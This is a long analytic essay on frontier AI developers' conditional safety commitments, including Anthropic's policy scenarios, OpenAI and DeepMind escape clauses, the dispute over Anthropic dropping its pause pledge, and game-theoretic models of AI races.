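Two of the three scenarios in Appendix A concern only "highly capable" models, so Anthropic's strongest commitments apply only if a model meets that definition. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

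Version 3.4 has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is met if AI progress accelerates to at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. The second test also requires that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling and that the trend points to even greater acceleration.

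Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not consider the second test met if progress from other sources fell by half and AI made up the difference. AI would then account for half of all progress, but the overall rate would be unchanged. AI could therefore do a great deal of Anthropic's research before the first two scenarios became relevant. The company wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it admits that this has been hard to define.

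### Anthropic's three scenarios

The first scenario applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

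This commits Anthropic to pausing only while it has a lead. Pausing for that long would delay the frontier, while pausing for longer would only let rivals overtake it. But Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant", and a lead of a few months may be too short to trigger the promise. If "soon" meant within six months, a company two months ahead would have no duty to stop. The clause could become more important if automated research let one company pull further ahead than usual.

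In the second scenario, competitors have strong safety measures. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has built a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, for its own highly capable frontier models, and will delay development and deployment until it can. This is a true matching clause, but it does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless or reveals too little for anyone to judge.

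The third scenario, "general upleveling", can apply now, because it doesn't require a highly capable model. It applies when there is strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a safety measure significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and that Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost. OpenAI, for instance, estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. If that monitoring were significantly better than Anthropic's and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, Anthropic would have to make "a significant effort" to meet or exceed that standard, but it would not necessarily have to delay anything.

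Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Appendix A doesn't require it to announce its conclusion. The public might learn of it from Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months and explain whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed the policy's thresholds. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk, at least one external reviewer must see a fuller version and comment publicly. The reviewer assesses the report's reasoning in general and doesn't have to determine what Anthropic's rivals are doing.

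Since version 3.1 (April 2026), the policy has also made explicit that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances. The company says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. The pauses it has since disclosed seem to fit this statement better than any of the three scenarios. The summer pause followed security incidents, and the November delay gave the company time to improve alignment and security.

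### When Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk

If none of the scenarios applies, Anthropic can justify continuing by pointing to what its rivals are doing. If it finds that systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how far the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

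This works much like an escape clause, although Anthropic no longer has a general duty to pause. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't have to stay more careful than its least careful rival.

Rivals' conduct can also make some security measures unnecessary. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their weights against the strongest attackers that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. A company that joined the regime would accept limits, but it would need less security because members would not have to treat one another as threats. This is a recommendation and not yet a promise.

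### Other developers

Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether similar organisations adopted similar ones. This escape clause sets no standard of proof and does not commit the company to being more careful than its least careful rival.

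Frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in the same month let rivals' releases affect how each company measures risk. Meta's most serious category was for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, while Microsoft and Amazon considered how much a model adds to the tools people already have. Under either approach, a model can look less dangerous once a rival has released something similar. The model may then not reach the threshold, so the company would not need an escape clause.

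OpenAI and Anthropic each set a weapons threshold against a fixed baseline, so a rival's latest release can't move a model below it. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in making known biological or chemical weapons with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release can still affect what each company does once a model is above the threshold.

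### Which clauses could stop a training run

The next table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic must do when a model has crossed a relevant threshold but its safeguards aren't ready. For OpenAI, stopping means withholding a High model from release and halting development of a Critical one. Anthropic's current duties to stop apply only to highly capable models.

| What the company knows about rivals near the same level | OpenAI since April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
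|---|---|---|---|
| There are none | Stop | Stop | Stop while it has a significant lead |
| All are careful | Stop | Stop | Stop until it matches them |
| It cannot tell | Stop | Stop | No duty to stop |
| At least one is careless | May relax its safeguards, but must stay more careful than that rival | May relax its safeguards | No duty to stop |

The most important difference is in the third row, "it cannot tell", which may be the usual situation because companies know little about one another's unreleased models. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, because its escape clause requires proof that a rival has been careless. Anthropic, however, has no duty to stop, because that duty requires proof that its rivals are careful or far behind.

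Of the promises that depend on rivals, only OpenAI's old promise to step aside and Anthropic's first two scenarios could stop a training run. Escape clauses only loosen rules that might have stopped one, and Anthropic's third scenario expressly doesn't require a delay. The OpenAI promise may no longer be in use. Anthropic's commitments depend first on the company concluding that it has reached a certain level of automation, and then on evidence, which rivals have good commercial reasons to keep secret. None of the developers that paused training in 2026 cited a clause about rivals as its reason.

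| Clause | Type | Trigger | Who judges | What follows | What the company must publish | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Binds a follower | A careful project is close to AGI first | Not stated | Stop competing and assist | Nothing specified | Yes, if still in force |
| OpenAI *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Escape | A rival confirmed to have a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | May lower safeguards, on four conditions | The change; it must also share supporting information | No |
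| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Escape | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | May lower safeguards | An acknowledgement of the overall risk | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Escape | Similar organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | May not adopt its own protocols | Nothing specified | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: in the lead | Binds only a leader | A highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Anthropic | Delay until risk is contained or the lead is gone | Nothing beyond regular Risk Reports | Yes |
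| Anthropic, version 3.4: careful rivals | Matching | Strong evidence that all rivals with highly capable models can contain the risk | Anthropic | Match them, and delay until it does | Nothing beyond regular Risk Reports | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: general improvement | Matching | A rival has a significantly better safeguard at comparable cost | Anthropic | Make a significant effort to match it | Nothing beyond regular Risk Reports | No duty to delay |
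| Anthropic, version 3.4: high risk across the industry | Escape, in effect | Anthropic relies partly on its relatively small contribution to the risk | Anthropic; its board and Trust if the argument plays a major role | May go ahead | Comparison with rivals, benefits and efforts to encourage regulation | No |

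## Do conditional promises produce restraint or excuse its absence?

A promise to cap only if a rival does can make restraint worthwhile for a company that doesn't much trust that rival. In the assurance game described earlier, company A should cap unconditionally only if *p*, its estimate of the chance that B caps, is at least one half. If A could instead see B's choice and copy it at once, it would get 4 when B caps and 1 when B races. The conditional cap is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is more than the 2*p* + 1 from racing whenever *p* is above zero.

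| A's policy | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Cap whatever B does | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Cap only if B caps | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

In practice A needs time to find out that B is racing, and gets 0 until it does. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year and A can rejoin the race where it left off. If A would find out after a month, it should make the promise if it thinks the chance that B will cap is above 1 in 13. If A would need three months, the chance must be above 1 in 5, and if A would never find out, the threshold is back at 1 in 2. A conditional promise removes most of the loss from being wrong about B, but only if A finds out quickly.

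The promise may also change what B does, if B believes it. In the assurance game, B has good reason to believe it, because A does best by keeping its word once B has capped. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would gain by breaking its word at that point, so B would want something more than the promise, such as a penalty for A if it races.

### Pledges that bind only once enough have signed

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signatories only when enough of them have signed. Suppose five developers consider a contract to train no model above a certain capability level, which takes effect only when all five have signed. A developer that signs alone carries on as before. If it wants joint restraint, it doesn't need to estimate the chance that the others will sign, because it loses almost nothing by signing if they don't. Once the contract is in force, however, each developer must trust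 that the others are complying, so the contract needs monitoring as much as any other cap does.

Whoever drafts the contract must decide how many of the five companies have to sign before it takes effect. If all five must sign, any one of them can block it. If four are enough, the fifth can carry on, and the signatories delay the frontier by no more than their lead over that company, unless the fifth company slows down because it has nothing to copy.

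*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes something similar for individual researchers at frontier companies, who would pledge to pause AI development if certain conditions were met. A company can replace one researcher who stops, but it would struggle to replace a large group who stopped together. The proposal is at an early stage, and its author was still asking what version researchers might accept.

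### How the conditions go wrong

Escape clauses can let the least careful company set the level for everyone. Suppose companies A and B each promise to keep their safeguards 10 points above those of their laxest rival, on an agreed scale. The laxest rival, C, scores 50, so A and B must score at least 60. If C cuts its safeguards to 20, A and B may drop to 30 without breaking their promises, although their own models are no safer than before.

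Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made a similar criticism of OpenAI's escape clause when it appeared in April 2025. He told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that nothing the companies say about safety is fixed. The clause partly addresses both criticisms, since OpenAI may use it only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must announce that it has done so. Other specialists praised the updated framework for its clearer risk categories.

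OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it slowed its Astra model in 2026. This is only weak evidence against Tegmark's fear, because the company may have had no confirmed case of a careless rival to cite.

Matching clauses have the opposite problem, because a condition that every competitor must meet will rarely be met. If five rivals are each independently careful with probability 0.8, the chance that all five are careful is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If each careful rival also had only a 0.8 chance of being able to prove it, the figure would fall to about 0.11. Anthropic's clause counts only competitors that have highly capable models or soon will. There might be only one or two of these at first, which would improve the odds. A law that made all the rivals careful together would also improve the odds, since their conduct would no longer be independent. A clause that tolerated one careless rival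 in five would have about a 0.74 chance of applying, but the careless rival might be the company at the frontier.

The company that made the promise also judges whether the condition holds, usually with little information about its rivals. Suppose company A is 80 percent sure that company B is careful and has promised to match B once it is 90 percent sure. B then publishes a reassuring safety report, as would every careful company and half of the careless ones. A's confidence rises to 89 percent (0.8 ÷ 0.9), so A has no duty to act even if B is careful. An outside inspection that only one careless company in ten could pass would raise A's confidence to 98 percent, but A has no commercial reason to ask for an inspection whose result might oblige it to stop. The European Union also judged its own condition when it offered deeper cuts in emissions if other rich countries made comparable efforts.

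Two companies can wait for each other. If A promises to stop once B has stopped, and B promises to stop once A has, both will go on training even if both promises are sincere, and each can name the other as its reason. An agreed starting date would solve this problem, and so would an assurance contract, because companies sign it before any of them has to stop.

### The dispute over Anthropic's change of policy

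These weaknesses were central to an argument that began when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that the change reversed the policy's starting position. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

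Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, argues that a company cannot know enough to write good binding promises years in advance. The old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its model weights from the most capable state attackers. He thought the company could do so in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. The old policy also distorted the company's judgement of risk. If staff concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, Anthropic might have to stop, so they felt pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Williams and Freund give this incentive as one of Anthropic's two main justifications for the change.

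The new policy reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's strongest remaining duties begin when it decides that a model is "highly capable", so the company still has an incentive not to decide that.

The critics mostly agree that the old promise could not work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that Anthropic should stop scaling up its models, but that stopping because of an old policy document would look like self-sabotage. The critics object to the broken promise because people relied on it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking it has made future trust harder, both among companies and between companies and governments. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments.

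Karnofsky answers that the policy was always open to revision and always contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund accept that the commitments were conditional in principle, but note that the broader version of the clause was in a footnote and that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, goes further and admits that many staff, himself included, showed poor judgement in describing the commitments as more ironclad than they were.

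The escape clause is also a weaker defence than it seems. It rested on the argument that the company would add little to a risk that others were creating. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now willing to cross a capability threshold first, and a company that goes first can't make that argument.

Mowshowitz expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices, since the company best known for caution has endorsed the logic of the race. Williams and Freund share part of this worry, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now drop their own promises without publishing more in return. Karnofsky replies that no frontier company would have stopped for long because of such a policy, so little is lost by admitting it. He adds that governments ought to know that companies cannot keep the risk low on their own. Williams and Freund prefer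 honesty to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, but they think that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

Karnofsky also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would see it that way too, so this alone doesn't rule one out. His argument is stronger if those companies don't want joint restraint even when they can have it. Neither of the two games would then describe them, and an assurance contract that needed their signatures would never take effect.

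Anthropic has replaced its old promise partly with a duty to match its rivals. Jared Kaplan said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better". Mowshowitz objects that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival is no comfort. He and Habryka would also replace the word "committed" with "intending". Mowshowitz rejected Thomas's suggested compromise, "committed to under this policy". He still expects Anthropic to do much better than its least careful rival, but by choice rather than because of any promise.

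The hardest critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that every AI company he could recall had promised to do something safe and expensive later and had "renege[d] as soon as the bill comes due". He allowed one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company DeepMind in order to sell it to Google with an ethics board. (Google, in Yudkowsky's account, then broke its side of the bargain.)

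Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with making the company prioritise blocking users who seek help with chemical and biological weapons, and Williams and Freund confirm that Anthropic has kept those protections. They took a lot of work but did not require Anthropic to stop training, and Yudkowsky's claim is about larger sacrifices. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, defended the company by saying it had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. That may well be true, but a promise is most useful to outsiders when conditions turn out worse than its maker hoped.

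Karnofsky had not expected a safety framework to make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, and Yudkowsky's pattern implies the same. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra because its framework required it to, regardless of what rivals did. This is a partial counterexample to both predictions.

Mowshowitz promised to admit that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. November's training delay, which did not depend on any rival, was the nearest thing to a test. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the forecasters' estimate of a two- to three-day effect suggests that the sacrifice was small. In December, Mowshowitz still called Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate". In April, he had written that he had more hope of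 a company taking a stand at that point than of one promising to do so later, and the year's pauses fit that remark well.

### "If the others do"

Company heads have also made conditional statements outside their frameworks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied. The longer answer in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), taken from Robert Wright's newsletter, shows that he had long hoped the companies would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near.

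Hassabis said that he would argue for a pause, not that Google DeepMind would stop. He added that a pause would need international collaboration, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. At the same meeting, Amodei agreed that a slower pace would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The campaign Stop the AI Race, quoted by SFist (2026), reports that he also said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race.

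Anthropic came closest to a promise in a post of 4 June 2026, "When AI Builds Itself", which said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if verification systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic also said that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* gives the background.

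Marcus called the offer insincere, telling Outlook Business that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". He linked this to the company's expected stock market listing. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, mocked a company that warned of extinction, raced ahead and then asked the government to save everyone from it. The AI researcher David Krueger holds almost the opposite view of the executives' motives. He told Canada's parliament, according to openparliament.ca, that they were desperate for something to defuse the race but generally convinced that nothing can. He pointed out that the fear of extinction is decades old and predates both Anthropic and OpenAI.

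One test of a company's sincerity is whether it works to make its own condition easier to meet. Anthropic said in June that its research institute would help build the verification systems a pause would need, which counts against Marcus's reading. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But mandatory outside audits would help rivals trust one another, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat them in several states. The article also includes OpenAI's reply that it is working on safeguards governments have yet to require.

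Altman did not say what OpenAI would do if others slowed. In June the company had argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hassabis was more specific in July, proposing that developers share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown, Semafor reported. The proposal begins to define a trigger and has someone other than the companies judge it, but it was not binding.

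Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July petition by writing, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They could, but stopping alone would probably cause little delay. His criticism is fairer when applied to those who haven't even said what they would do if their rivals stopped.

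Campaigners have been asking AI companies for a conditional promise. Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. Nearly 200 people marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026 to demand this, according to exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’*. The organiser, Trazzi, added China to the condition for a further march on 11 July. Sloan, who joined one of the marches, admired the demand because it was concrete and the companies could conceivably meet it. More than 300 people had marched in London in February with a simpler request, that company heads publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026).

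The campaign's pledge is close to an assurance contract for the chief executives to sign. They would give up little by signing, and a refusal would suggest that the company wanted to race even if nobody else did. But the pledge has two of the weaknesses described above. It binds no one until every major developer, including the Chinese ones, has paused, and it sets no date for them all to stop together. Trazzi expects enforcement to follow once everyone has agreed.

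By September 2026, none of the executives' statements had become a commitment with a defined trigger. Anthropic revised its policy a month after its June post, but the revision contains no duty to pause when rivals pause. In September Amodei published a plan for pacing that left the slowing itself to coordination among companies and governments. He committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They could give a rival that had promised to stop if Anthropic did the confirmation it would need that Anthropic had stopped.

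## When does each side choose to race although both would prefer a cap?

An evaluator inside Anthropic could tell a rival that Anthropic had stopped, but the news would lead the rival to hold back only in an assurance game, not in a prisoner's dilemma. To work out which game developers or states are in, researchers have built models in which each side chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. In these models, precautions slow a side down, the winner of the race gains most, and a catastrophe hurts everyone, including those who were careful. The models differ mainly in how much worse a catastrophe is than losing the race.

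### Cutting safety to win

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e*, also between 0 and 1, is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

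In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. Suppose all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and then one cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

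With two teams, *µ* = 1 and the greatest enmity, both choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have had a 50 percent chance of winning, but its expected payoff would have been 0.5. Both would therefore prefer a shared cap, but each would gain by breaking it.

The outcome changes when every team's capability is public, because then only the gap between the best team and the second best matters. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves the second team no reason to compete. The second team could win only by setting its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the gap were only 0.1, the leader would have to cut its safety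 to 0.2 to deter the second team.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to *µ* = 2 and gives the chance of disaster in percent.

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Each knows its own | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

Greater enmity never lowers the risk, and extra teams usually raise it. Extra teams can lower the risk only when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak. With *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five.

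In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', since a team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. The model doesn't cover the knowledge that a conditional cap requires, which is whether a rival is keeping its promise, because the teams make no promises. More knowledge also doesn't always increase the risk. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if all capabilities are public. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite later work in which changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

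The model's most important assumption is that no outcome is worse than losing to a sufficiently hated rival. When enmity is at its maximum, a team's payoff is 0 whether it loses or a disaster occurs, so a team that expects to lose has no reason to be careful. Anything that improves the loser's position makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to firms that promise in advance to share very large profits, and treats such promises as a way to weaken the incentive to cut safety.

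### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that builds it.

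Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so if others are racing it may as well join and try to win. Take an invented example with two firms, where AGI brings its builder 10 with probability 0.8 and makes each firm lose 60 with probability 0.2. A firm that builds alone gets 8 − 12 = −4 on average. If its rival is building, a firm gets −12 by staying out and 4 − 12 = −8 by joining with an even chance of winning, so it joins. If its rival stays out, it stays out too, because it then gets 0 rather than −4. This is an assurance game, and a reliable promise from either firm not to build would end the race.

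Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, they can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore have opposite effects on safety in an industry of two companies and an industry of ten.

Gan (2026) quantifies the pressure to race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, each laboratory chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. That share determines how quickly it gets from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Getting there sooner improves the laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, which increases the danger to all the laboratories.

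In Gan's model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by more than a threshold he calls the hurdle. Under a shared rule, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, which reflects only the delay in receiving the money. A racing laboratory's hurdle is much higher, for two reasons. With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent. Each could also lose the prize to a faster rival, which adds another 7.5 percentage points.

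| | Computing power for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

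These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. He also assumed that, for a given research share, the number of laboratories does not change the total danger. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, extra rivals can make each one slow down, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

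In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for most of the risk of catastrophe, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. Ending only the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. Making each laboratory count all the danger it adds, with the contest still running, cuts it to 33 percent. Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove both problems, because no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and would help foreign rivals. Laboratories would be sharing the research itself, whereas in the 2013 model they learn only how strong their rivals are, which can tempt them to gamble.

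The two models differ somewhat on what happens when one company slows down alone. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, its competitors respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, a little restraint leads competitors to slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory would keep without it, where *N* is the number of laboratories. That threshold is three times this amount with three laboratories and 15 times with five. If the prize is below the threshold, competitors speed up.

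### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. Two states compete to develop superintelligence, and each either pauses or races. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so its victory never causes a catastrophe. Racing lowers the safety level *s* to 0.85, which leaves a 15 percent chance that the state loses control if it wins. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. The winner's advantage *W* lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the winner takes everything.

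The chance of winning depends on the capability gap *Δ* and on technological uncertainty *σ*. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − *s*)/*σ*), which is about 4.5 when *s* = 0.85 and *σ* = 0.1. With these values, two equally capable states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice, but if only one races, its chance is 82 percent.

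The thresholds in the paper's appendix come from comparing what a state gains and risks by racing. Let *P* be its chance of winning if both states race or both pause, *Q* its chance if it alone races, and *S* its chance if it alone pauses.

Suppose first that the rival pauses. Racing raises the state's chance of winning from *P* to *Q*, which is worth *W*(*Q* − *P*). But a fraction 1 − *s* of its wins now end in catastrophe, and each of those takes it from 1 down to −*C*, at a cost of *Q*(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*). It does better to pause if the cost is at least as large as the gain, which means that

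*C* ≥ *W*(*Q* − *P*) / (*Q*(1 − *s*)) − 1.

Now suppose that the rival races. Racing raises the state's chance from *S* to *P*, but the extra wins come from a rival whose own wins were just as dangerous. They are therefore worth *sW*(*P* − *S*), and the only outcomes that become less safe are the few that the state would have won by pausing. It does better to pause if

*C* ≥ *sW*(*P* − *S*) / (*S*(1 − *s*)) − 1.

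For level states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, *P* is 0.5, *Q* is 0.818 and *S* is 0.182. The first threshold is then 1.59 and the second is 8.86. The table gives one state's average payoff at three values of *C*.

| *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Each copies the other |
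| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

At *C* = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once *C* passes 1.59, a joint pause becomes stable, but a race is stable too, so a state that pauses has to trust its rival to do the same. At *C* = 2 a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause. At *C* = 4 that threshold falls to 31 percent. Above *C* = 8.86 a state should pause whatever its rival does.

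The second threshold is so high because pausing alone reduces the risk only slightly. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both states race and still 12 percent if one pauses, since the other will probably win the race.

When one state is ahead, a fourth outcome is possible: the leader pauses and the follower races. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* = 0.2 and *C* is 2. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it will probably win even at the slower pace. The follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Above *C* = 3.6, the follower pauses as well. A large lead therefore makes a joint pause easier if both sides fear a catastrophe enough, but otherwise the leader pauses while the follower races.

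A smaller prize also favours restraint. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two thresholds for level states fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's odds by much less. In the model, *σ* measures how much luck determines the winner. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations somebody always wins.

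For the same reason, two states that "pause" here still compete, and one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. Pausing is therefore more like a cap that rises as safety improves than a ban, and restraint is attractive because a state that pauses can still get superintelligence. The figures also assume that anyone who slows down enough can fully guarantee safety.

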